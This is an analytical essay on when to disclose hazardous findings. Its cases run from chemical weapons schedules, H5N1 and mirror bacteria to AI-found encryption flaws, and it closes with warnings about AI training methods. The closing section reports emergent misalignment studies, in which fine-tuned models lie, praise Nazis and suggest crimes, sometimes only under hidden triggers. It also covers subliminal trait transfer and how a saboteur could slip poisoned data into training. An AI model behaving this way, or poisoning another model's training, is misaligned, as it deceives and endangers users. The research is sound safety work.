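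Many entries cover a whole family of compounds by describing the part of the molecule that all members share and listing a range of options for the rest. With ten options at each of three positions, for example, one entry would cover 1,000 compounds, including many that nobody has ever made. A weapons maker therefore can't escape the list by changing a few atoms. A chemist can tell whether a compound belongs to the family by comparing its formula with the entry. The entries contain no instructions for making the compounds, and they need not reveal which ones work best, although some name well-known agents as examples.

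The Novichok nerve agents were missing from the schedules for more than twenty years. Soviet chemists developed them during the Cold War, and one of them, Vil Mirzayanov, revealed the programme in the early 1990s, so governments had heard of the agents for most of that time. The usual explanation for the omission is that Western officials feared listing the agents would show other states and terrorists which compounds to investigate. In a 2009 cable that later leaked, the US State Department told its diplomats not to start conversations about a memoir by Mirzayanov and to discourage others from discussing it. This is consistent with a fear of spreading the information, though the department may also have wanted to avoid a quarrel with Russia. In 2013, the OPCW's scientific advisers still reported that they had too little information to comment on whether Novichoks existed.

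The agents were illegal despite the gap. According to Chemistry World, the treaty bans using any chemical as a weapon, listed or not, so the chlorine attacks in Syria broke it even though chlorine is not on the schedules. But a customs officer can't learn from a general ban which compounds to look for. Listing a chemical also gives the OPCW the right to monitor it and the ingredients used to make it. States may keep small amounts of Schedule 1 chemicals, which inspectors track to the milligram.

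In March 2018 someone tried to kill Sergei Skripal, a Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, with a Novichok in Salisbury, England. Russia denied involvement. That October, Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed adding Novichoks to Schedule 1. According to the Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*, members argued for months before agreeing. Russia called the proposal politically motivated and, according to AFP's *Watchdog bans UK attack poison in historic first* (2019), put forward its own list of similar chemicals, which it said the United States had developed. In November 2019 the treaty's members adopted both proposals by consensus, changing its schedules for the first time.

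To control Novichok agents, governments had to publish descriptions of them. These let companies and inspectors identify the compounds the rules covered, but they were also available to anyone looking for a weapon. By 2019 the descriptions probably gave such people little help, because the Salisbury attack had already shown that Novichoks worked. Listing the agents in the 1990s would have revealed more, but it would have allowed two decades of monitoring. That monitoring probably would not have prevented the attack, since a government that secretly keeps a poison is unlikely to declare it.

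### Describing the effect without the ingredient

In American workplaces, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces the Hazard Communication Standard (29 CFR 1910.1200). The standard requires anyone who makes or imports a hazardous chemical to supply a safety data sheet describing its dangers and how to handle it, even when the maker wants to keep the chemical secret for commercial reasons.

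The maker of a chemical product may keep an ingredient's name off the safety data sheet as a trade secret, but may not leave out the hazards or the precautions. For example, a factory worker using a degreaser with a secret ingredient can still read that the vapour causes dizziness, that the job requires gloves and good ventilation, and what to do after a splash in the eyes. In place of the ingredient's name, the sheet shows only that the maker is withholding it as a trade secret. According to OSHAcademy's *Trade Secrets*, the maker may also withhold the exact percentage. Since a 2024 revision, it has to give a standard range instead, such as 10–30%.

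If a worker collapses and the treating doctor or nurse needs to know a trade-secret ingredient, the company must disclose it immediately. NOAA's *Trade Secrets* explains that the clinician, not the company, decides whether there is an emergency. The company can ask for a written statement of need and a confidentiality agreement only afterwards, when circumstances permit. Outside emergencies, a request must be in writing and give one of seven health reasons, such as choosing protective equipment or measuring workers' exposure. The person asking must also explain why they need the chemical's identity, as the LSU Law Center's *Trade Secrets* notes.

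The first version of the rule, published in 1983, let only health professionals ask for the name of a secret ingredient outside emergencies. A steelworkers' union challenged the rule, and in May 1985 an appeal court upheld most of it but ordered changes to the sections on trade secrets. OSHA (1985) amended the rule that November, giving workers and their representatives the right to ask too. The court had also objected to letting companies withhold an ingredient's name from workers as a trade secret when competitors could easily identify it by analysing the product.

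This arrangement works because gloves and ventilation protect people who don't know what they are handling, and a rival who wants to copy the degreaser learns little from a warning to keep it away from the eyes. But workers can't look up new research on a chemical without knowing its name, and have to trust the maker's account of its dangers. The rule also protects a company's profits rather than the public's safety. Since a leak might lose the maker some customers but would not give anyone a weapon, officials can be generous about who sees the secret.

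The equivalent for a training recipe would be to tell developers which symptom to test for and how to remove it, without naming the cause. This would help only if they could remove the symptom without knowing its cause. Knowing only the symptom did not help OpenAI with its models' habit of mentioning goblins.

### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two research teams altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely passed from one person to another. Ron Fouchier's team in the Netherlands submitted a paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in the United States submitted one to *Nature*.

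The US government asked an expert panel, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, whether the papers were safe to publish. Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu* reports that the first eight reviewers received the manuscripts in October, with instructions to protect them and destroy them after use. The rest of the board soon joined the review, and in December the board recommended publishing the findings without the experimental details. Butler and Ledford, in *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, give two reasons for withholding the details: a terrorist might use them, and more laboratories might start working on the viruses, which would make an accidental release more likely.

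Some readers had a good reason to see the details. Health officials who test wild birds, for example, would want to know which mutations to watch for. Both journals agreed in principle to cut the papers if the US government created a way to give the missing parts to researchers who needed them, but Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire* reported that no such system existed. The World Health Organization (WHO) was also concerned that the new research could undermine an agreement reached earlier that year, under which countries shared samples of flu viruses and expected to share in the benefits of research on them. The National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) lists a statement of this concern among the official responses.

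In February 2012 a WHO meeting in Geneva favoured full publication. The US government asked its board to look again at the papers, which had been revised, and at new information from the researchers. On 30 March the board voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and by 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. One member complained that the way officials had arranged the meeting favoured publication. The government accepted the board's advice in April, and both papers appeared in full within about two months.

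The new information probably changed some votes. But the original recommendation was also impractical, because it relied on a system for sharing the details that nobody had built. It would have protected less than it seemed to, because removing the details from the papers would have hidden only what Bostrom calls the data. By December 2011 newspapers around the world had already reported the idea that a laboratory could make H5N1 spread between mammals, and the argument over censorship had drawn attention to it.

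### The botulinum toxin that was less dangerous than it seemed

Botulinum toxin, which certain bacteria produce, is the most poisonous substance known. In October 2013 scientists from California's public health department announced that they had found a new type in a patient sample, the first in more than 40 years. CIDRAP's *Scientists find new botulinum toxin, withhold genetic details* reports that none of the seven antitoxins available from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had neutralised it in mice. Doctors and officials therefore learned that the government's emergency stockpile might not protect people against it.

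After consulting several government agencies, the scientists left the toxin's genetic sequence out of their papers. Their journal normally required authors to put such sequences in a public database, but it made an exception. According to Scientific American, the journal planned to add the sequence once someone had made an antitoxin. Waiting was sensible because the sequence would be much less useful to an attacker once doctors could treat the victims.

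GBH's *Worries About Unusual Botulinum Toxin Prove Unfounded* (2014) reported that the CDC had waited two years to receive the bacteria from the health department. When its scientists tested the toxin on mice and on cells in the laboratory, the antitoxin in the country's emergency stockpile neutralised it. The sequence had been withheld because of fears that the antitoxin would not work.

The CDC also needed the bacteria themselves and had apparently been waiting for them since before the announcement, so the withheld sequence was only partly responsible for the delay. But with the sequence, other laboratories could have compared the new toxin with known ones, and some might have doubted the claim sooner. In April 2014, KNKX (2014) reported that experts still found it unclear who should decide what to withhold or how legitimate researchers could see the withheld information.

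Withholding the evidence for a warning makes the warning hard to correct. A false alarm could lead developers to give up useful training for years, with no way of checking whether they need to. Someone who finds a dangerous training recipe could reduce that risk by asking at least one independent group to repeat the result before telling anyone else.

### Graded access to AI-designed toxins

Researchers led by Microsoft's Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz found that AI tools could redesign known toxins so that the software used to screen synthetic DNA orders would miss some of them. The team worked only on computers and made no toxins. It told screening companies privately and helped them improve their software before preparing a paper for *Science*, a process similar to coordinated disclosure in computer security. The team also tried to build a system for sharing its findings before it published.

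According to The Tech (2025), *Science* rejected the first version because its description was too vague for anyone to reproduce the study. Horvitz was not surprised, since replication by bad actors was "the exact same thing we're trying to avoid". The journal wanted enough detail for others to repeat the work, as patent law requires, but the authors wanted readers to believe the result without being able to repeat it.

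They published the finding in October 2025 and let a non-profit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, control the sensitive data and methods. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes the arrangement. Researchers applying for access explain who they are and what they intend to do. The material is divided into tiers, from low-risk summaries to the most hazardous data and code, so applicants can receive only what their work requires. The authors also gave the organisation money to run the system, which *Science* had never used before.

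The H5N1 papers had lacked such a system. It suits cases where the people who need the details are few and easy to identify, such as makers of screening software and researchers who study biological weapons. Everyone else can learn that the weakness existed and that companies have reduced it. The system still depends on the reviewers' judgement, and an approved researcher could leak the material. It would be harder to use for later AI developers, because some of them might be the people from whom the details should be kept.

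### Mirror bacteria, a warning not to start

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned their colleagues not to try to create mirror bacteria. Unlike the bird flu and botulinum researchers, who already had their results, they were warning about something nobody had yet made. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Living things build their DNA from one form and their proteins from one form, and a mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout.

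Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, argued that a mirror bacterium could evade much of the immune system in people, animals and plants, because immune defences recognise molecules partly by their shape. The viruses and other predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might also be unable to attack it. It could therefore spread through the environment and cause fatal infections in many species. Most of the group had at first doubted the danger, and some had spent years hoping to build a mirror organism themselves.

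"Confronting Risks of Mirror Life" asked governments not to permit research aimed at creating mirror bacteria and asked funders not to pay for it. It also recommended that nobody make certain components, including a complete mirror genome. But it recommended no new restrictions on individual mirror molecules, which may make useful medicines, or on most research into synthetic cells. Listing these exemptions tells most researchers in the field that they can carry on. Critics of nuclear secrecy had wanted a similar list of unrestricted subjects.

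This warning was unusually detailed. A roughly 300-page technical report accompanied the article and discussed how scientists might one day build a mirror bacterium. An extremist could read that as a suggestion. The authors reasoned that scientific progress would lower the technical barriers anyway, and that public discussion had to begin while they were still high. They estimated that the ability to create mirror life was at least a decade away, so no working recipe existed yet.

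In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) go further and call secrecy "infeasible and destabilizing". The materials and skills are spread around the world, and a government that saw a rival hiding its work might suspect a weapons programme and start its own. They recommend that the United States publicly commit to never creating mirror life, even if it suspects that others are trying, and a secrecy order would signal the opposite.

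### How researchers responded to the warning

Two people who co-wrote the article said in Think Global Health that, as far as they knew, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped. After a February 2025 meeting at Asilomar, California, they and nearly 100 other researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless future research convincingly showed that it would not pose severe risks. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that several American funders have ruled out paying for such work, and that UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium. As recently as 2019, the US National Science Foundation had awarded $4 million to a project to design and build mirror cells.

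That is a strong response to a warning with no legal force, but it is hard to know how much of it the warning caused. Some of the people who stopped had helped to write it, and Ireland notes that funders had scaled back or abandoned several projects. Researchers could also give up mirror bacteria and keep nearly everything of value. Sebastian Oehm, one of the authors, told BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that mirror molecules are very useful and not very dangerous, while mirror bacteria are the reverse. A company whose risky training made its model better at business would have to give up much more.

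Persuading others where to draw the line proved harder. Much of the argument concerns the ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins. A mirror ribosome would make mirror medicines easier to produce, but it would also remove one of the main obstacles to a mirror cell. At a September 2025 workshop described in the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), one participant suggested that making a mirror ribosome might be a red line. Others thought that large technical hurdles would remain even then, or that it was too early to choose safety measures. Oehm wants the line drawn well short of a living mirror bacterium, because even a small breach of a line just before the final step could be disastrous. However, an earlier line would forbid more useful research.

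Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in Britain, was disappointed that major scientific bodies had not at least agreed to a moratorium on work deliberately aimed at creating mirror life. Such a moratorium would be easy to understand, but it would not cover someone who made the components of mirror life for another purpose.

Some scientists doubt the danger itself. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, points to animal studies in which short chains of mirror amino acids provoked strong immune responses. He also argues that several common antibiotics should work on mirror bacteria, but early computer simulations by Fady and a colleague suggested that few would. Whether mirror bacteria would evade the immune system is less certain, and Fady's organisation is offering grants to test this with mirror molecules, without building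 anything close to a living cell.

Mirror life was still hypothetical in November 2026, when *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, 2026) explained the science to officials. Nobody can yet test the whole prediction, and making the bacterium to test it would be wrong. But Perrin could challenge the warning, and Fady could look for ways to test it, because the reasoning behind it was public. Scientists who doubted the botulinum warning, by contrast, had to wait for a sample.

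## What happened when governments warned of encryption flaws found by AI?

In December 2026, after AI models found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet, US officials urged people to replace old encryption without saying which kinds were weak. Within hours, readers were using the instructions to work out which kinds those probably were. The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria, by contrast, had published their reasoning so that others could check it.

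### The encryption in question

Public-key cryptography lets two computers that have never shared a secret set up a private connection, and lets a computer check who signed a piece of software. Its security depends on mathematical problems that seem to require more computation than an attacker could manage. Nobody knows for certain how hard these problems are, so a new idea can weaken a system that has worked for decades.

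The security researcher Steven Bellovin outlines the history in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026). The security of RSA, which dates from 1978, probably depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. Elliptic-curve cryptography came later and needs shorter keys. A powerful enough quantum computer could break both, so the US standards agency, NIST, ran a public process to find replacements and released the first in 2024. The main post-quantum standards use mathematical structures called lattices.

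Within each family, key size affects how hard a system is to break. Many websites use 256-bit elliptic curves, which engineers had expected to take about 2<sup>128</sup> steps to break. Larger curves should take far more.

### Six announcements in four days

Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI found the flaws separately while testing unreleased models. They reported the flaws privately to the US government, according to the companies' joint statement of 5 December (Anthropic, 2026).

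The public got a hint on 30 November, when The Information reported that OpenAI's chief research officer had told staff to stop using the company's AI on mathematics that might break cryptography. int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026) quotes his fear that a breakthrough could "melt the internet". He named problems underlying RSA, elliptic curves and lattices, so readers could infer little about the target from his list.

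The National Security Agency (NSA) issued its warning on 2 December to people who run or supply the government's classified and military systems. In a separate statement to the public, the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the White House's cyber office gave a calmer assessment. Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* names eight technology companies that supported the move to new encryption the same day.

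Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which the NSA had briefed, confirmed the discovery on 3 December, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*. Late that day NIST posted a short statement. Soghoian (2026) points out in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that NIST did not link to the statement from its home page or news pages.

| Date | Who | What they disclosed | What they left out |
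|---|---|---|---|
| 2 December | NSA | AI companies had found weaknesses in some encryption in use, and operators of sensitive systems should switch immediately | The affected algorithms and the cost of an attack |
| 2 December | NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office | The findings posed no "immediate and widespread threat" | The same details |
| 2 December | Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle | They supported switching as soon as possible | Which companies had made the discoveries |
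| 3 December | Britain's NCSC | The discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in use, but posed no immediate threat | The affected algorithms |
| 3 December | NIST | It remained confident in the post-quantum standards and would soon set earlier dates for retiring older ones | Which older standards were weaker, and apparently anything about the private findings |
| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI | The weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics and did not affect the post-quantum standards | The affected algorithms, their methods and exactly when they made the discoveries |

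### How the instructions gave a clue

In its technical guidance, the NSA told operators to record which algorithms each system used and to look especially for any missing from the agency's approved lists. Its examples of missing algorithms included all elliptic curves except two large ones, but not RSA. For systems that could not switch yet, the agency suggested larger versions of the old methods, such as RSA with 3,072-bit keys.

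Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, published *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* the same day (Valsorda, 2026). Valsorda argued largely by elimination. The NSA had mentioned no advance in building quantum computers, so the new attack probably ran on ordinary computers. The agency was telling everyone to adopt the lattice standards, so those were presumably sound, and it still accepted RSA and the larger curves as stopgaps. That left the 256-bit curves, which Valsorda concluded were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought".

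Valsorda also noticed that the NSA now allowed a common form of hybrid encryption, which combines an old method with a post-quantum one. The agency had previously advised against hybrids, and he took the change as a sign of how much it wanted people to hurry.

Ryan Hurst, who has worked on earlier transitions to new encryption, was less sure. In *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (2026), he pointed out that the agency's earlier guidance already specified the larger curves and 3,072-bit RSA, so he would have expected the same list with or without a new attack. Garrett (2026) added in *What do we do with keys?* that the NSA typically recommends only one algorithm in each broad family. An algorithm's absence from the list therefore doesn't show that it is insecure.

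These objections weaken the inference but do not refute it. The list is better evidence that the algorithms on it are safe than that those left off are broken. The NSA had left the smaller curves off its lists for years, but it would hardly have recommended RSA as a stopgap if it knew that RSA had just become easy to attack. Since officials had confirmed that something in use was weaker than people believed, the smaller curves were an obvious candidate.

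More hints came on 3 December, when the cryptographer Bruce Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him one widely used 256-bit curve was broken. The same day, Google announced that its Chrome browser would stop trusting certain keys on that curve in March 2027. The keys belong to certificate authorities, the organisations that vouch for websites' identities. Outsiders can't tell whether Chrome's engineers knew about the discovery or had drawn the same conclusion as everyone else. Bellovin also thought some elliptic curves were no longer strong enough, but he relied on Valsorda's analysis, so his agreement adds little evidence.

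By 7 December, neither the government nor the two AI companies had confirmed which family was affected. The smaller curves remain a plausible guess.

The advice to adopt post-quantum encryption revealed little about which older method was flawed, because the new standards replace both RSA and elliptic curves. The temporary measures revealed more, because anyone who recommends a stopgap has to distinguish the old methods people can keep using for now from those they can't. The NSA could have left the stopgaps out, but then some operators who were unable to switch might have stayed on a weak algorithm or moved to one.

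An attacker who guesses the family correctly still has to find the method. But people have studied these problems for decades, and an attacker who reads a credible report that a better attack exists learns that the search is worth the money. The companies kept secret what Bostrom calls the data, but part of the idea became public.

### What the vagueness cost

The official messages seemed to conflict. The NSA described a "significant threat" and told operators to act immediately, while the joint statement issued that day played down the immediate danger. The head of the British agency recommended a "measured approach" for most users, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026).

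Separating the audiences resolves part of the conflict. Adversaries can record encrypted messages today and decrypt them when they have a better attack. Bellovin notes that the NSA wants to keep some secrets for 75 years or more, so even an attack that is decades away is urgent for the agency, but he is not worried about someone reading his Amazon purchase history in 75 years.

Experts sent mixed messages too. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said his company had been briefed and called the matter "a big deal". *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes his advice to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected. According to *Pointers to cryptographic analysis* (Shostack, 2026), Prince then retreated to telling people to follow the NSA's guidelines, which Shostack found "not very clear". Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA,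 thought people were reading too much into the warning. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

Some of these people may have meant different things by "broken". Cryptographers call an algorithm broken when someone finds an attack that takes fewer steps than it should, even if the attack would take too long to carry out. Suppose a new attack cut the work from 2<sup>128</sup> steps to 2<sup>100</sup>. Cryptographers would be alarmed, because the attack would be about 270 million times faster. But a machine performing a billion billion steps a second would still need about 40,000 years to finish it. Without a figure for the real attack, readers could not tell whether the alarming and calming messages contradicted each other.

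The vagueness also led people to suspect the wrong algorithms. On 30 November Anthropic had published research on lattices, the mathematics behind the standards that the government wanted people to adopt. Bellovin found the result interesting but impractical, because using it would take a quantum computer "noticeably larger than the size of the universe". Two days later, Otto presented the NSA's warning as following from this research. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, were more careful, writing that the connection was unclear and that the NSA had left its lattice recommendations unchanged.

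A reader who believed the two were connected could have decided to avoid the new standards, the opposite of what officials wanted. NIST's statement of confidence did not rule out a connection, because it seemed to concern only the published research. Anthropic and OpenAI ruled one out on 5 December. They could probably have done so on the first day without helping an attacker, since the NSA was already recommending the lattice standards.

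Investors also reacted. Constantin (2026), in *Prince*, reported that bitcoin had fallen to a two-year low by 3 December. Wheatley (2026), in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*, reported losses of more than 20% for bitcoin and 15% for Ethereum, another cryptocurrency. The day after the warning, owners of four bitcoin wallets that had been inactive since the network's first year moved 50 bitcoins from each to newer, more secure addresses. The warning's vagueness was probably not the only cause of the fall. Bitcoin relies on a 256-bit elliptic curve, so a precise warning about such curves might have lowered its price even more.

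Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, suspected that the NSA had known of the weakness for a decade and kept using it for surveillance. The evidence is thin, because although the NSA did stop recommending 256-bit curves in 2015, it was also worried about quantum computers then. Ollie Whitehouse, the British agency's chief technical officer, called the discovery "new", but he may have meant only that it was new to him and his colleagues.

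Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, worries most about a rushed upgrade. He compares it to the work that prepared computers for the year 2000, but without the years of planning and testing. A hurried change costs more and can put important systems out of action. So far this is a prediction, and the risks of rushing have to be weighed against those of switching too late.

### Who should have known?

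Soghoian argues that the government should brief cryptographers and let them talk. As he understands it, those who already know are sworn to secrecy, and anyone who speaks could be cut off from the most significant event in their field. The public therefore must rely on fragments from people who may or may not have inside knowledge. He also wants NIST to speak for the government, because many cryptographers distrust the NSA, which both breaks codes and protects them.

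There was a precedent that same week. Before Anthropic published its lattice research, it shared the results with outside cryptographers in the Cryptography Incident Review Group. The group said publicly that the work was interesting but did not threaten encryption in use, which gave readers who could not follow the mathematics an expert opinion.

Secret findings are harder to handle this way. As with nuclear secrets, experts who answered questions about some algorithms but not others would reveal which one was affected. But cryptographers could have agreed in advance on a few safe statements, such as whether the finding was genuine and roughly how soon ordinary users needed to act. Whitehouse did something similar when he confirmed that the discovery was valid. Several independent experts would have been more convincing than one official, though less convincing than a mathematical proof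 that the finding was genuine, if it could be given without revealing the method.

The companies had good reason to withhold the method. Nobody can repair a weakness in mathematics, so every affected system has to change algorithms, and attackers could use a published method in the meantime. Anthropic and OpenAI restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their best models and added safeguards to stop customers from developing similar attacks. They may have kept the discovery dates secret because a rival could use them to estimate how capable a model must be to find the weaknesses.

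However, withholding details can only delay their discovery by others. Two companies had found weaknesses separately within a few months, and they acknowledge in their statement that "American labs are not the only research labs". They have not made clear whether their discoveries overlapped, but if they did, a third group may soon find the same weaknesses. The published records on secrecy orders contain no evidence of this kind.

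### The NSA's proposed limits on research

On 6 December, Reuters reported that the NSA was considering much wider restrictions. According to its article, which appears as The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, two people familiar with the matter described three proposals:

- People in the AI industry would need government security clearances for sensitive cryptography research.
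- AI companies would limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in encryption.
- The NSA would get a first look at any significant code-breaking discovery.

The sources also told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. Anthropic had been holding back since October, and Google's work had nearly stopped in November. Soghoian describes this as the NSA shutting down the research. Reuters could not establish whether the proposals would become formal requirements, how widely they would apply or who would enforce them.

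The secrecy orders of 1978 affected only people who had already invented something and applied for a patent, whereas these rules would control who could look for a discovery. Governments often require clearances for private employees who do sensitive government work, but have rarely used them to restrict theoretical science.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and thought officials were right to decide who sees what, and when. Limiting access would reduce the chance of a leak while the old encryption is still in use.

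Critics doubt that the plan would work. Soghoian says there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math". AI companies employ researchers from around the world, and Wheatley notes that a clearance rule could shut foreign staff out of research they had done themselves. One source described Anthropic's researchers as extremely frustrated by the pause. Companies abroad would be free to continue, and some experts put the best Chinese models only about 90 days behind the leading American ones.

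Giving the NSA the first look at a new attack is contentious because the agency also spies, so it could use the attack before telling anyone to defend against it. Castro (2026), in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, recalls that the NSA had influenced a NIST standard for generating keys, which NIST withdrew after leaked documents exposed this in 2013.

Castro also cites the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the Clinton administration proposed in 1993. Government agencies would have held keys to its users' messages. The computer scientist Matt Blaze found a serious flaw in the chip, and the administration eventually abandoned the plan. A rule that lets only cleared researchers look for flaws could prevent an outsider from finding such a flaw today.

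A long pause would also make the replacement harder to trust. As Anthropic and OpenAI argue, cryptographic systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them. Valsorda took some comfort from Anthropic's lattice research because it showed that a leading laboratory had attacked the new standards and found no practical way to break them. If the laboratories stop trying, everyone will be moving to standards no longer tested with some of the best available tools.

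Limits on customers seem the easiest of the three proposals to defend. The companies have already begun to impose them, and they make it harder for a stranger to rediscover the attack with a commercial model. But they also restrict academic cryptographers who are customers.

### Why a ready replacement helped

Hurst and Valsorda disagreed about what was broken, but both told readers to start using post-quantum encryption, beginning with messages that have to stay private for years. Hurst wrote that no one could tell from the public wording which of them was right, and that "we don't need to settle that to know what to do".

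They could agree because NIST had published the replacement two years earlier. It relies on different mathematics from RSA and elliptic curves. The prospect of quantum computers had also given organisations a reason to adopt it, and many had begun. The government was asking them to carry out an existing plan sooner, so most of its advice could be specific without describing the flaw.

The change will still be slow. Some devices can't accept a new algorithm without new hardware. A website can adopt a new certificate, but visitors remain exposed while their browsers still trust an old one that an attacker could forge. Hurst points to another security upgrade, which US agencies were supposed to complete by December 2009. Nearly seventeen years later, some federal internet domains still lack it. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, but many organisations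 will take longer, and the method will need protection until they finish.

A developer who hears that an unnamed training recipe is dangerous has no equivalent standard to adopt, so a warning has to identify at least the class of training to avoid.

The secret method for breaking encryption should also lose most of its value over time. Once people have replaced the weak algorithms, an attacker who learns the method can read old recorded messages but can't break into new connections. A dangerous training recipe would stay useful to a malicious reader no matter how many other developers had switched to something safer.

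## What warnings about training methods have AI researchers given so far?

Researchers who discover that a way of training AI has a harmful side effect have mostly published enough for anyone to repeat the work, whereas the companies that found the encryption flaws in 2026 withheld their methods. Publishing has gone well for accident hazards, where hardly anyone wants the result. But a published warning can end up in the training data of later models, and a 2025 experiment suggests that this may change how those models behave.

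### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on programming requests, each paired with an answer that contained insecure code. The user had not asked for insecure code, and the answer did not warn about it. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. Betley's team named this effect emergent misalignment. It did not appear in a model they trained on secure code.

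The size of the effect depends heavily on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight questions the researchers picked afterwards because the results were interesting, but 6% of the time on 48 questions they chose in advance.

Emergent misalignment is mainly an accident hazard. Schreiber and Goldstein imagine a defence ministry that fine-tunes a model to refuse fewer requests and ends up with one that deceives its users. The ministry would gain nothing from the deception, so telling the ministry exactly what kind of data to avoid is safe. Someone who wants a malicious model and controls its training doesn't need the paper, because they can directly train the model on malicious answers.

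The finding is more useful to a saboteur who can slip data into someone else's training, because flawed code looks more innocent than openly malicious data. But the developer under attack needs the same information. Without it, they would probably expect bad code in the training data to produce only more bad code.

### What other researchers did with the details

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect with insecure code at OpenAI and found that training on wrong advice in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance, also produced misaligned models. When the researchers asked a model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, and it is harder to catch when checking data by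 eye.

Wang and colleagues also found a pattern of activity inside the models that they linked to a "toxic persona". They proposed using it as an early warning because it sometimes revealed a problem before their ordinary tests did. When a model had become misaligned after training on insecure code, fine-tuning it on just 200 harmless examples removed the misalignment that their tests could detect.

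Other researchers looked for ways to prevent the problem. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) compares methods for companies that let customers fine-tune their models. The best method overall was to mix carefully selected safe examples into the customer's data.

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment on 12 models that anyone can download. Only two, both very large, became misaligned in both training runs, and three more did so in one run. They also saved copies of each model during training. In five of the seven runs that ended in misalignment, the model had learned at least 90% of the task before the misalignment appeared, so a developer could have stopped training before that point and lost little of what the model would have learned.

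Stopping training early still means the model learns the task less well. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different training schedules for one narrow task. When they compared models that had learned the task equally well, no schedule had clearly produced a better-behaved model.

The most important follow-up, by Dubiński and colleagues, showed that some of the repairs were weaker than they looked. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to the researchers' ordinary questions, but when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

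They found the same pattern with insecure code. They trained GPT-4o on a mix of 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary helpful conversation. It gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, but the rate was 25% when they asked it to answer in a programming format. Training on 10,000 harmless examples after the insecure code did not fully remove the effect. A developer who relied on the 200-example repair and the standard questions could have released a model that still misbehaved when users wrote about code.

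This correction came about a year after the original warning, and Betley was one of its authors. The researchers could reuse the original data and test each proposed repair.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Also in 2025, Cloud and colleagues warned of an effect they called subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to a related model through seemingly unrelated data. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes their experiment. The researchers told a "teacher" model to be obsessed with cats, had it continue lists of numbers, and then fine-tuned a "student" model on those numbers. The data never mentioned cats, but the student sometimes became obsessed with them too, answering a question about its favourite animal with "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

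Schreiber and Goldstein note that Cloud and colleagues showed misalignment, as well as harmless traits such as a love of cats, spreading when one model learns from another's output. Many developers train models this way, and they can't spot the problem by reading the data because it contains no noticeable sign of it. They should therefore find out which model produced the data and how that model behaves.

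The case for openness is weaker here than with insecure code, because a saboteur would value data that passes inspection. There is still a strong reason to publish, because a developer who has not heard of the effect has almost no chance of suspecting it.

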